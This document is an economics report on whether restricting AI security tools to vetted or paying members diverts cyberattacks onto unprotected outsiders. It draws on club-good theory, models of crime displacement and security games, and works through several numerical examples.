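# When AI safety protections become club goods: who bears the displaced risk

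## The question, and the argument to be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) can search a company's software for flaws, draft repairs, and flag forged voices or suspicious payments. Some of these protections are open to anyone, while others are available only to paying customers or organisations that a developer has vetted. Economists since James Buchanan have used the term "club good" for something that members share, that they can keep from everyone else, and that gets crowded if too many join. When a protection against crime works like a club good, an attacker who finds members too hard to attack may target someone outside the club.

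Suppose two firms sell concert tickets online, with similar booking systems and similar numbers of stored card details. One has an AI model that finds and repairs flaws in its code; the other has a small IT team and no such model. A criminal has time to attempt one break-in this month, and the card details at either firm would fetch $100,000. Before the repairs, an attempt on either firm would succeed one time in five, for an expected gain of $20,000, so the criminal might as well choose at random. After the repairs, an attempt on the firm with the model succeeds one time in fifty. The expected gain there drops to $2,000, so the criminal always picks the other firm. The chance of a break-in falls from one in ten to zero at the firm with the model and rises from one in ten to one in five at the other. The criminal's overall chance of success is still one in five.

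The numbers are invented, but the criminal's rule is standard. In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), an attacker picks the defender with the highest product of asset value and chance of a successful attack. The protected side of the example also has a real counterpart. Under a programme named Project Glasswing, the developer Anthropic gave some US firms early use of a flaw-finding model. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese firms that could not get the model. Mosk did not measure whether attackers then turned to other targets.

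In this report, a protection is any measure that makes a target harder to attack or an attack less damaging. A target is a person, household or organisation that an attacker might choose. A member is a target that has a given restricted protection, and an outsider is a target that does not, so the same hospital can be a member for one protection and an outsider for another.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the choice that caused it. The extra risk to the second ticket seller is a negative externality of the first one's repairs. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) formally models the same effect. A defender who covers a target more heavily than the others do gives the attacker a reason to go elsewhere. Externalities can also be positive. In the model in *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019), a breach at one firm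 exposes what its contacts have shared with it, so the firm's security benefits them too. When the attacker chooses targets strategically, firms in that model can spend too much on security as well as too little.

A good is excludable if its provider can withhold it from anyone who does not pay or is not admitted. It is rival if one person's use reduces the amount or quality left for others. A flaw-finding model behind a login is excludable, and it is somewhat rival because it runs on limited computing power. A published repair is neither, because anyone can install it without leaving less for others. In the ticket case, repairs to the member's own code help only the member. But if the model finds a flaw in a component that both firms use, and the component's maker publishes a fix, the outsider also gains if it installs the fix.

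### Where the protection sits

Potential victims hold some AI protections directly, such as models that search code for flaws and detectors of fraud, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and deepfakes (forged audio or video of real people). In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of organisations had adopted AI for security, most often to detect phishing. The best tools are less evenly spread. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, observes that the defensive advantage goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems. It cites IBM's annual study of data breaches, in which organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. Some of that saving probably comes from these organisations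 also being better staffed and better run.

Developers build other protections into an AI model or the service around it. They train the model to refuse requests for help with a crime, and they run filters that block suspect requests and answers. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) also include control over who may use the model. These measures benefit everyone an attacker might have chosen, including people who have never heard of the model, so they do not divide potential targets into members and outsiders. The burden falls on users. A restriction can reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The tradeoff is sharp for models that find flaws, because the same skill helps defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them. A developer that admits only vetted organisations protects everybody against misuse of the model, but it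 also makes outsiders of all the defenders it does not admit.

Other protections are part of common infrastructure, such as the updates that phone and browser makers install automatically and the spam filters that mail providers run. These are default-on, meaning that every user has them unless they switch them off. Such protections are often excludable in principle, since a mail provider could charge for its spam filter, but where the provider includes them for everybody, no user of the service is an outsider.

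Attacks move between targets mainly because of protections that victims hold, since those are what make one target harder to attack than its neighbour.

### Moving to another target, moving to another model

Protection causes diversion when it sends an attacker from one target to another, and deterrence when it lowers the return to attacking in general, so that attackers make fewer attempts. Both can happen at once, and the displacement rate measures the mix. It is the share of attacks averted at protected targets that reappear at unprotected ones. In the ticket case the rate is 100%, but it would have been zero if the criminal had given up crime.

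"Displacement" can also describe an attacker who is refused by one AI model and turns to a less guarded one. This differs from the movement of attacks between targets, because the victim may stay the same while only the tool changes. It limits how long any developer's safeguards can hold a capability back. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) expected many other developers to have models of similar hacking skill within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Mosk reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that two leading Chinese models perform on hacking tasks like US models released four to seven months earlier. More generally, Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once some model reaches a given level of performance, the cost of replicating it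 falls steeply. For the movement of attacks between targets, this mostly affects timing, since members of a restricted programme have their head start for months rather than years.

### Six premises

The complaint that restricted protections push risk onto outsiders, and that public ones should replace them, rests on six premises:

1. Providers withhold some protections from outsiders.
2. Attackers can switch targets cheaply.
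3. Attackers can tell which targets have the protection.
4. When members become harder to attack, attackers' effort moves more than it shrinks.
5. The targets that attackers hit instead are less able to bear the loss.
6. Public or default-on protection would fix this at an acceptable cost.

Any of these six premises can be false while the other five are true. The first four together form a prediction about what attackers do. The fifth, about bearing the loss, adds a grievance about the predicted outcome, and the sixth adds a policy to address it.

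The easiest premise to grant is that providers withhold some protections. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for how developers should share AI with hacking skills, sets out three levels of access: promote it widely, manage it, or deny it by default to all but a few defenders. In its example of managed access to a potentially high-risk system, security companies, operators of critical infrastructure and software suppliers could use the system, while small businesses and the general public could not. But a developer that withholds its best tool may still offer others. Anthropic also offers Claude Security, which uses the company's public models to scan code and suggest repairs. If a tool like that catches the flaws criminals would actually have used, outsiders lose little by not having the stronger one.

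It is less certain that attackers can easily switch targets. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that before advanced AI, most stages of an attack needed a skilled person, from picking the target to moving around inside its network. Networks differ, so attackers have to repeat much of that work for each new victim. AI reduces the work, but it does not make targets interchangeable for an attacker who wants something only one of them has. Bono argues that when states go after high-value infrastructure, better detection pushes them towards simpler methods, but they stay with the same target.

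The risk to a firm without the protection depends on whether attackers can tell who has it, and a repaired flaw shows no outward sign. In the example of the two ticket sellers, the criminal might know that one of them has the model but not which. The expected gain from attacking either is then the average of $2,000 and $20,000, or $11,000. If a break-in costs $15,000 in time and tools, it was worth attempting before the repairs but no longer is. The criminal leaves both firms alone, and the firm without the model is safer because its competitor bought it. If the criminal had known which firm had the model, attacking the other would still have offered $20,000 for $15,000 of effort.

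Murphy and Stone's account gives reasons both for and against expecting members' protection to divert attacks to outsiders. They conclude that the supply of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks, and that weak targets were never in short supply. Where skilled hours are scarce, an hour that a criminal does not spend on a member is free for somebody else, so diversion should be strong. If AI makes attacks take so little effort that a criminal can try everyone, the outsider faces an attack whatever the member does, and the member's protection diverts nothing. Murphy and Stone do expect a surge of attacks on what they call trailing-edge organisations, those with old software, few security staff and slow repairs, but they attribute this to attacks becoming easier rather than to better defences elsewhere. Attacks on small firms would rise under either cause, so a rise alone cannot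 show that members' protection is to blame.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders would be less able to absorb a loss. In the World Economic Forum survey, small organisations were twice as likely as large ones to report insufficient resilience against cyberattacks, as did 37% of non-governmental organisations, 23% of public-sector organisations and 11% of private-sector ones. These are self-assessments, and they cover only weakness, which is one part of how an attacker chooses the next target. Bono's attacker also weighs value, so a bank with middling defences can be more attractive than a charity with none, and some diverted attacks may land on targets that can absorb the loss.

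Whether displacement raises total losses depends on both how much effort moves and how much the new victims lose. Let *d* be the displacement rate, *M* the average loss when an attacker hits a member, and *O* the average loss when an attacker hits an outsider. Each attack averted at a member prevents a loss of *M* and adds *d* × *O* elsewhere, so total losses rise only if *d* is greater than *M*/*O*. If outsiders lose three times as much per attack, a displacement rate just above one third raises total losses. If they lose half as much, total losses fall even with complete displacement. The fourth premise, that effort moves more than it shrinks, corresponds to a rate above one half, which is the right threshold only if an outsider's average loss is about twice a member's. Any rate above zero means more attacks on outsiders, even if total losses fall.

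The last premise could fail even if everything before it held. Opening a tool to all defenders opens it to criminals too, which is why *Asymmetry by Design* recommends the widest access mainly for lower-risk capabilities. Access also doesn't guarantee use. Security updates are usually free to install, yet according to UK government figures cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of businesses have a policy of applying them within two weeks, and only 40% have two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. When the World Economic Forum asked what stood in the way of using AI for security, 54% of organisations named a lack of knowledge or skills. The firms with the most flaws could easily fail to use a flaw-finding model that is open to everyone. An update that installs itself avoids this problem, though somebody still has to find the flaw and write the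 repair.

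## What makes a protection a club good

A provider might withhold a protection because it would work less well if more people used it. James Buchanan introduced the theory of such goods in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Economists at the time sorted goods into private ones, such as a sandwich, and public ones, such as national defence. Buchanan thought few goods, if any, were purely public, and he wanted a theory for the ones in between.

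His standard example was a swimming pool. As the Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* explains, swimmers who form a club have to decide how big a pool to build and how many members to admit. Each decision depends on the other, because a bigger pool comfortably holds more people, and more members make a bigger pool affordable.

### How a club decides when to stop growing

In the formal theory, each member's wellbeing, or utility, is U(*y*, *X*, *s*), where *y* is the money the member has left for other things, *X* is the size of the shared facility and *s* is the number of members. Utility rises with *y* and *X*. It may also rise with *s* at first, because people like company, but it falls once the facility gets crowded. In the simplest case, the members are identical and split the facility's cost *C*(*X*) equally, so a member with income *M* keeps *y* = *M* − *C*(*X*)/*s*.

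The club chooses *X* and *s* together to make each member as well off as possible. It should enlarge the facility until the amount that all members together would pay for a little more of it equals the cost of providing it. It should admit members until

cost to each member of one more person's crowding = *C*(*X*)/*s*².

The right-hand side is roughly what each existing member saves when a newcomer takes on a share of the bill. The textbook chapter *Club goods and local public goods* derives it from the same budget.

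Suppose several similar firms jointly hire four security analysts to watch their networks and respond to break-ins. Each analyst costs $150,000 a year, so the team costs $600,000. If the analysts could always respond at once, they would save each firm $200,000 a year in losses from attacks. But the firms sometimes have to wait their turn, and each firm in the club adds $6,000 a year to every member's losses from waiting.

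| Firms in the club | Each firm's share of the cost | Each firm's loss from waiting | Each firm's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 9 | $66,667 | $54,000 | $79,333 |
| 10 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 11 | $54,545 | $66,000 | $79,455 |
| 20 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |

The tenth firm saves each of the other nine $6,667 and costs each of them $6,000 in extra waiting, so they let it in. An eleventh would save each member only $5,455 for the same $6,000, so they turn it away. The formula also gives ten members, since $600,000 divided by 10² is $6,000.

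Four analysts is also the right number for ten firms, if the wait depends on how many firms each analyst serves. A fifth analyst would add $15,000 to each firm's bill but reduce its waiting losses by only $12,000. Dropping to three would save each firm $15,000 but increase its waiting losses by $20,000.

However, eight analysts serving twenty firms would do just as well, because each firm would still pay $60,000 and lose $60,000 from waiting. *Clubland Revisited*, a working paper from Louvain, shows that this is a general problem for Buchanan's theory. If cost rises in proportion to the size of the facility, and members care only about how crowded it is, then infinitely many club sizes are equally good. A single best size requires another condition, such as costs that rise faster than the facility grows, or members who dislike a large group even when there is plenty of room. The paper concludes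 that for many goods that get crowded, the largest possible membership is better than keeping anyone out, provided that the facility can grow. The ten firms therefore have a good reason to refuse an eleventh while they can't hire more analysts, but a much weaker one once they can.

### Charging for a good does not make it a club good

Many writers use "club good" for anything that is excludable and non-rival. Marciano's history of the idea, *James Buchanan* (2021), defines it that way, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives streaming services as an example. The economist Todd Sandler uses a stricter definition, which rules out pay-per-view television because one more viewer costs nothing and takes nothing from the others. Fraser and Hollander also make congestion part of the definition in *On Membership in Clubs*.

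The stricter definition is more useful here because it distinguishes exclusion that prevents a loss to members from exclusion that only wastes a benefit. When the ten firms turn away an eleventh, they avoid real delays. But suppose a company charges $2,000 a year for a program that repairs flaws, and a small charity would get $500 of benefit from it. Another copy would cost the company nothing, but the charity doesn't buy one at that price, so the $500 of benefit is lost and nobody gains.

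Buchanan accepted this point in a 1968 book chapter, *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, writing that charging users for a purely public good must be inefficient in this way. But he also considered the drawbacks of giving the good away. Taxes to fund it discourage useful activity, and a political decision about how much to produce will give some people more than they want and others less. Prices raise the money from users and show how much they value the good. Buchanan concluded that whether to charge has to be decided case by case. The charity's lost $500 is a drawback of selling the program, to be weighed against the drawbacks of funding it some other way.

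### Sorting AI protections

Five things that AI protections depend on come out differently on this test.

| Protection or resource | Can the provider exclude outsiders? | Does one more user make it worse for others? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software filter | Yes, if sold separately | Hardly at all | Priced, but not a club good |
| Model that needs scarce computing power | Yes | Yes, while capacity is short | Club good in the short run |
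| Shared pool of threat reports | Yes | Usually not, and new members may improve it | Withheld, but mostly not a club good |
| Human analysts | Yes | Yes | Club good |
| Capacity to vet applicants | Yes | Yes, applicants delay one another | A crowded entrance to some other good |

A second firm can run a phishing filter without weakening the first firm's copy, and checking one more message takes very little computation. A provider that sells the filter only to premium customers may need the revenue, but excluding others doesn't spare those customers any congestion.

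The large models themselves do get crowded. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a new misuse filter and capped usage when it restored access to its model Claude Fable 5 at the start of July 2026. The filter can serve any number of users, but the computing power behind the model can serve only so many. Later that month Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions at about half the standard usage limits, and people on cheaper plans had to buy credits. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand. This is crowding in Buchanan's sense, but the objection in *Clubland Revisited* applies. A developer can add computing power, which makes crowding a weaker reason to keep anyone out.

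Crowding does not explain the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models, which are especially good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview that it kept the model from general release because of its large increase in capabilities. In June 2026 the company released Fable 5 to the public and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, only to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch, describes the two as identical apart from Fable's limits on what users can do. Anthropic charged the same price for both. A request to either model probably uses about the same amount of computing power, so a shortage can't be the reason only Mythos 5 is limited to vetted partners.

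Each new organisation given access to Mythos 5 still adds risk, because it brings more accounts that a criminal could steal and more employees who could misuse the model. This resembles crowding, except that most of the harm would fall on people outside the programme. If the members set the size of the programme by Buchanan's rule, they would count only the harm to themselves and admit too many organisations. That is a reason for someone other than the members to decide who gets in. It also means that, unlike in the cases of the charity and the repair program, keeping a defender out is not always pure waste.

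*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from opening a model at the level of Mythos Preview to the public at $67.9 billion. To get below $1 billion, a benchmark the paper takes from the California AI law SB 53, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. The uncertainty is large, and the paper's range runs from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent. The paper treats these figures as audit targets and calls for independent evidence from developers that identity checks, monitoring and protection against stolen accounts achieve them. A programme can therefore turn away thousands of honest defenders and still miss the target if a few attackers get in through members' accounts.

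Checks like these take staff time, so vetting gets crowded too, and each application lengthens the queue for the others. But an organisation that has passed the checks needs little further attention, apart from monitoring. If a hospital is waiting only because nobody has read its application, rather than because computing power is short or it was judged untrustworthy, hiring more reviewers would solve the problem. Sandler adds that a club makes sense only if excluding people takes few resources. Turning people away from a swimming pool takes a gate and a ticket, while vetting an organisation for access to a dangerous model might take weeks.

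Firms share threat reports, which describe recent attacks, so that others can recognise those attacks. One firm can read a report without using it up. *Clubland Revisited* notes that members of a telephone network benefit from having more subscribers, and a pool of reports is similar, since each new firm may have seen an attack that the others have not. But with enough readers, one of them may leak the reports to the attackers, who then change their methods. Firms may also be tempted to read without contributing. Marciano quotes Buchanan's view that people are reluctant to share costs if they think they can get the benefits without paying. Shutting out firms that never contribute can therefore keep the pool going, even though their reading doesn't use up the reports. It is harder to justify shutting out a small firm that would report what it sees but can't afford the fee.

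Human analysts are the clearest club good of the five. While they work on one member's network, they can't help the others, but most firms don't need a whole team all year, so sharing makes sense. Crowding is worst when a flaw in widely used software affects every member in the same week. AI could do part of the analysts' work, and the scarce resource would then be computing power, which is easier to expand than a skilled workforce.

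### What happens to those outside

In Buchanan's basic model, the firms that the first club turns away hire four analysts of their own, and the whole population ends up in clubs of the best size. Later versions of the theory allow for a single club that leaves some people out, but those people only go without the club's benefits. Someone who can't join a swimming club, for example, is no worse off than before the pool was built.

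A security club can leave outsiders worse off if it diverts attackers to them. In the example, the analysts prevent $140,000 of losses at each of the ten firms, or $1.4 million in all, for $600,000 in pay, so the members are $800,000 better off. Suppose that 30% of the attacks the members avoid reappear at other firms, which lose the same amount per attack. The outsiders then lose $420,000, and the overall gain shrinks to $380,000. If more than 57% of the attacks reappeared elsewhere, the outsiders would lose more than the members gain. Total losses from attacks would still be lower than before, but by less than the analysts' pay.

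Diversion also distorts firms' willingness to pay, which Buchanan used to show what a good is worth. A firm deciding whether to join compares being in the club with being outside it, and being outside is more dangerous if the club diverts attacks. The firm is therefore paying partly to avoid being the next target. A club could have eager applicants and high fees even if it did little to reduce the total harm.

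Buchanan's own standard of fairness poses a problem for such a club. Marciano traces it to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who held that unanimous consent was the only sure guarantee against injustice in distributing taxes. Everyone in the club agrees to its terms, but the firms that receive the diverted attacks were never asked. Buchanan often expected people to settle such harms by bargaining, as two neighbours can over bonfire smoke. Bargaining is harder here because the people harmed are numerous and can't know in advance which of them an attacker will choose. Buchanan thought voluntary cooperation tends to fail in large groups.

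Protection can also help people who don't have it. In his 1968 chapter, Buchanan pointed out that a neighbour's fire extinguisher makes one's own house a little safer, and that a vaccination protects people other than the recipient. Unlike fire or disease, though, a burglar or hacker who meets resistance might look for an easier victim.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

If AI safety were a public good, the question of who bears the displaced risk would matter little, because nobody could be excluded from the protection. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) argues that AI safety is largely non-excludable because AI and its risks are global. The paper defines AI safety broadly, as the measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, and argues that the benefits of a measure already in place "naturally extend" beyond whoever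 created it. Its main examples are methods for understanding what happens inside a model and for making models more reliable.

Knowledge about AI safety is mostly a public good, because researchers usually publish their methods and any developer can then use them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise treats joint research on AI safety as close to a public good, and predicts that companies will do too little exploratory work because much of the benefit goes to others. Safeguards inside a model are also public goods, since they protect people who have never used it.

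Most protections that potential victims hold are excludable. A team of analysts works only for the firms that have a contract with it, and a flaw-finding model scans only the code of those who can use it. Outsiders may benefit when shared software is repaired, but this is not automatic. Vetting the model's users is a mixed case because it protects everyone against misuse of the model, but only approved users can use the model for defence.

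Blomquist and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that computing power, funding and skilled people are both rival and excludable, and they distinguish safety, which is a public good, from the tools that produce it, which may not be. They also observe that US restrictions on AI exports could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". They leave for further research whether some safety measures have benefits that a company can keep to itself through patents or trade secrets, while their failures harm everyone.

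The distinction between safety and its tools works for a risk that everyone shares, such as losing control of a powerful AI system. A tool that lowers that risk lowers it for everyone, whoever owns the tool. The distinction works less well for crime, where one firm can be safe while its neighbour is not. The tool's owner gets most of the safety, and when the tool succeeds, criminals may attack the neighbour instead.

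The two cases also need different remedies. Blomquist and colleagues worry that companies will spend too little on safety because others share the benefit without paying. A firm that buys protection for itself keeps much of the benefit, and it may even spend too much if its protection shifts some of the harm onto others.

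## How one target's protection affects the others

Economists have long asked whether people who protect themselves against crime help or harm their neighbours. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, discussed how a single potential victim's reasons for reducing crime can differ from those of victims as a group. In his model, protection changes only the chance of a theft. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, also considered protection that reduces how much a thief gets, and thieves who may or may not see the protection before they choose a house.

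### Safes and window bars

Shavell imagines a place with many identical households, many identical thieves and no police. Thieves keep breaking into houses until another break-in would no longer be worth the effort. If houses yield less, thieves stop sooner.

Protection can divert thieves to other targets, deter theft in general, and reduce what a thief takes after getting in. Shavell calls the last effect theft reduction. One household among thousands can't noticeably change how profitable theft is, so it ignores deterrence when deciding what protection to buy. If all households add the same protection at the same time, it doesn't divert thieves, because the house next door is just as hard to rob.

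Suppose thieves break into 10 of 100 houses each year and take $1,000 each time, so a household loses $100 a year on average. A safe costs $60 a year and halves what a thief gets, but thieves can't see it from the street. A household that buys one on its own still has a 10% chance of a break-in, so it saves only 10% of $500, or $50, which is less than the safe costs. If all 100 households buy safes, though, every break-in yields only $500, and thieves might cut back to six a year. The average loss then falls to 6% of $500, or $30, so each household saves $70 for its $60. Shavell proves more generally that spending on hidden protection is always too low from the point of view of victims as a group.

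Suppose the households consider window bars, which also halve what a thief gets but are visible and cost $80 a year. Thieves avoid the first house to install them, and its chance of a break-in drops from 10% to, say, 1%. Its average loss falls from $100 to $5, so the bars save it more than they cost. Its neighbours install bars for the same reason. Once every house has them, there are six break-ins a year, and each household loses $30 on average and pays $80 for its bars. That total of $110 is more than the $100 it lost when nobody had bars. But no household takes its bars down, because it would then be the easiest target on the street.

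Visible protection can also be worthwhile for the group, and households may even buy too little of it. If the bars cost $60, installing them on every home would leave each household $10 better off. But if thieves could barely see the bars in the dark, a household acting alone would divert few thieves to other homes and might not install them. In Shavell's model, the diversion effect rises from zero without limit as thieves see protection more accurately.

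The formal model has the same structure. Let *x* be a household's spending on protection, *s*(*x*) the amount a thief takes, and *p* the chance of a break-in. Write *s*′ for the change in the amount taken when *x* rises by a dollar, *p*′ for the change in everyone's chance when all households spend another dollar, and *p*₁ for the change in one household's chance when only that household does. These changes are all negative. Each decision-maker adds protection until the last dollar saves exactly a dollar:

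| Who decides | Stopping point | Effects that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One household, hidden protection | −*p* × *s*′ = 1 | Theft reduction |
| One household, visible protection | −*p*₁ × *s* − *p* × *s*′ = 1 | Diversion and theft reduction |
| All households together | −*p*′ × *s* − *p* × *s*′ = 1 | Deterrence and theft reduction |
| Society, if theft is only a transfer | −*p*′ × *s* = 1 | Deterrence |

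With hidden protection, the household ignores deterrence and has no diversion to count instead, so it buys too little. With visible protection, it still ignores deterrence but counts the benefit of diverting harm to other targets. It then buys too much if diversion is larger than deterrence, and too little if diversion is smaller.

### Whether the stolen money counts

Shavell does not count theft itself as a loss to society, because the thief gains what the victim loses. He counts only spending on protection and the effort that thieves put into stealing. By that standard, the safes in the example are a waste. They prevent four break-ins a year, each of which would have taken a thief $500 to $1,000 worth of effort. If the average is $750, the safes save $3,000 of effort, or $30 per household, but cost $60 per household. The victims would still want them because they also care about keeping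 their money. Shavell finds that victims acting together always buy more protection than is best for society by this measure, while a household acting alone may buy more or less.

This seems a poor way to count the harm from most cyberattacks. A hospital that can't use its records for a week loses far more than the criminals gain. Shavell notes that anyone who counts stolen property as a loss and ignores thieves' effort ends up with the victims' collective standard, which is close to the one Clotfelter used. If we counted both, the safes would save $100 per household, $70 of victims' losses and $30 of thieves' effort, and the failure to buy them would look worse.

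Counting theft as a cost strengthens the case for protection and makes the shortfall in hidden protection a definite loss to society. It doesn't settle whether there is too much visible protection. The $80 bars still leave every victim worse off, but if the thieves' effort also counts as a cost, the bars save enough of it to produce a net gain.

### The risk to a firm left outside

In Shavell's equilibrium, all households end up with the same protection. When a protection is restricted, however, some targets go without it, and simple arithmetic shows how their risk changes.

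Suppose 100 firms face 20 attacks a year, so each has a 20% risk. A share *m* of them buys visible protection that always works, and the displacement rate is *r*. The members avoid 20 × *m* attacks, and *r* × 20 × *m* of these land on the 100 × (1 − *m*) outsiders, on top of the attacks the outsiders already faced. Each outsider's risk is therefore multiplied by

1 + *r* × *m*/(1 − *m*).

If 30 firms buy the protection and every averted attack moves, an outsider's risk rises from 20% to 28.6%. If *r* is 0.18, a rate suggested by evidence on car theft in Mexico, it rises only to 21.5%. The effect is much larger when few outsiders remain:

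| Share of firms protected | Outsider's risk if *r* = 1 | Outsider's risk if *r* = 0.18 | Total attacks a year if *r* = 0.18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 28.6% | 21.5% | 15.1 |
| 50% | 40% | 23.6% | 11.8 |
| 70% | 66.7% | 28.4% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 200%, or two attacks a year | 52.4% | 5.2 |

When 90 firms have the protection and *r* is 0.18, the total number of attacks falls by almost three quarters, but each of the ten remaining outsiders faces more than two and a half times its original risk. Evaluators who looked only at the total would consider the protection a great success. To judge the risk to outsiders, they would need to know how many targets are still unprotected as well as how many attacks move.

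The displacement rate, *r*, will probably fall as membership grows. When 30 firms are protected, an attacker who gives up on one of them has 70 others to try. With 90 protected, attackers would have to compete over the remaining ten, which may have the least worth stealing, so some would give up. If every firm were protected, there would be nowhere for attacks to go. But for outsiders' risk to stay at 21.5% while membership rises from 30% to 90%, *r* would have to drop from 18% to under 1%. Attackers who scan the whole internet automatically might find the last ten firms as easily as they once found seventy, in which case I would not expect so large a drop.

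Rising risk to outsiders also makes membership more attractive. Suppose an attack costs a firm $100,000 and the protection costs $25,000 a year. At first an outsider expects to lose $20,000 a year, so the protection isn't worth buying. With *r* at 0.18, the outsider's expected loss passes $25,000 once about 58% of firms are members, and from then on every remaining firm wants to join. The 100 firms could therefore settle with either none or all of them protected. Protecting all of them would cost $2.5 million a year and prevent $2 million of losses.

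Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, found the same kind of tipping in a model of banks that decide whether to hire guards. Each new guard sends robbers towards unguarded banks, which gives those banks a stronger reason to hire. In one of their examples with four banks, either two or all four hire guards, but never three, even though three could be best for the group. Banks may therefore hire too many guards or too few, and knowing that guards displace robberies isn't enough to tell which. Their data on Italian banks fit the model's assumption that robbers move to unguarded banks. Over half of the robberies that a new guard prevented at one bank reappeared at unguarded banks nearby, while robberies at guarded neighbours didn't increase.

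Shavell suggested taxing protection where people buy too much of it and subsidising it where they buy too little. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni point out that a tax may not solve this kind of problem, because it changes the price without coordinating the banks. A rule requiring guards at every bank in a market, or at none, would coordinate them directly, but the regulator would have to know which is better.

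### Many defenders and one attacker

Shavell's window bars example shows how people can compete not to be the easiest target. *Multidefender Security Games* analyzes how far this competition can go. In its simplest model, each defender has one target and chooses how much of the time to protect it. The attacker sees these choices and attacks the least protected target.

Suppose an attack would cost any one of ten firms $100,000, and full protection costs each firm $30,000 a year. If all ten protect themselves half the time, a firm that raises this to 51% of the time is no longer attacked. The others then have to match it, and this continues until all ten have full protection. Together they spend $300,000 a year to avoid a single attack that would have cost $100,000. No firm can safely drop out, because the attacker would certainly choose it. The more firms there are, the more they spend relative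 to the loss they avoid.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that for a broad class of protections, a firm whose risk doesn't depend on its neighbours should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss. Each of the ten firms starts with an expected loss of $10,000 but spends $30,000. This is rational for the individual firm, because it would lose $100,000 if it were the only easy target.

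But the attacker in *Multidefender Security Games* always attacks somebody, even when every target is fully protected and there is nothing to gain, so the model leaves out deterrence. If the attacker would give up once success became unlikely enough, some of that $300,000 would reduce the number of attacks. The result shows how bad the race can get when *r* is 1, and is not a forecast of cybersecurity spending.

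Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, make almost the opposite simplification. They consider one defender of an AI system, who pays for testing and repairs, and one attacker, who decides how hard to search for a way in. They work out the cheapest combination of testing and repairs that makes the attacker stop. Because the model has no other target, it can't distinguish an attacker who has given up from one who has moved on. A real company may also be unable to tell the difference, since it sees only that the attacks have stopped.

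Some security spending doesn't add to the race between targets. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models people who can divide their money between preventing attacks and self-insurance, which reduces their loss if an attack succeeds. Offline backups are one form of self-insurance. If attackers can't tell which firms have backups, one firm's backups don't make its neighbour a more likely target.

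### When attacks spread

In the models so far, an attack harms only the target it hits. But malicious software can spread from one firm to its customers and suppliers, so a firm that keeps it out also protects them.

Lelarge studied this case with a large network of computer users. Each user who invests in security lowers the risk for everyone, including people who spend nothing, so users invest less than would be best for the group. The incentive to invest can weaken as more people do, because the network is already safer, whereas each new guard at the banks made the next one more valuable.

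Contagion can lead to too much protection as well as too little. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) gives an example with five people connected in a star, one in the centre and four around it. An infection starts with one of them at random and can spread along the connections. The best plan is to make the person in the centre fully immune, since every path between the others runs through that person, and to protect the other four only lightly. There is also a stable outcome in which the four are fully immune and the centre is only lightly protected. The person in the centre has little reason to add protection when the neighbours are immune, and the neighbours stay immune because the centre could infect them. This outcome has fewer infections than the best plan, 0.16 on average instead of 0.64, but protection costs about three times as much because the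 four outer people are immune instead of the one in the centre.

Acemoglu and his co-authors then let an attacker choose where to start the infection after seeing how well protected everyone is. One person's protection now makes the infection less likely to spread to others but more likely to start with them. Which effect is larger depends on how easily the attacker can aim. If it is easy to single out the weakest target, people compete to avoid being chosen and can spend too much on protection. If precise aim is very hard, the attack is close to random and they spend too little. In an example with two connected people, this competition raises each person's chance of being immune to 66%, compared with the ideal 63%, a much smaller excess than in the ten-firm case.

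*Multidefender Security Games* also simulates attacks that can spread between 64 connected targets, divided among different numbers of defenders. When attacks rarely spread, more defenders led to more overspending on protection. When attacks spread easily, the main problem was underspending, which was worst with a moderate number of defenders, each responsible for several targets. Such a defender gains little from diverting an attacker to another defender's target if the damage may spread back. Defenders also tended to neglect the central targets on the borders between them. With a separate defender for each target, spending was often close to the best level again. On three pieces of real power networks, overspending was the more common problem even when failures spread fairly easily, but only when control was divided among many defenders.

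These results assume that protection works equally well against direct attacks and attacks that arrive through a partner. Bono objects that supply-chain attacks break this assumption. In an attack like the one on the software company SolarWinds, a compromise of the supplier passes automatically to its customers, however well they guard against direct attacks. Protecting the supplier helps all of its customers, while a customer's own protection does much less to keep the compromise out.

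### More private defence, less shared information

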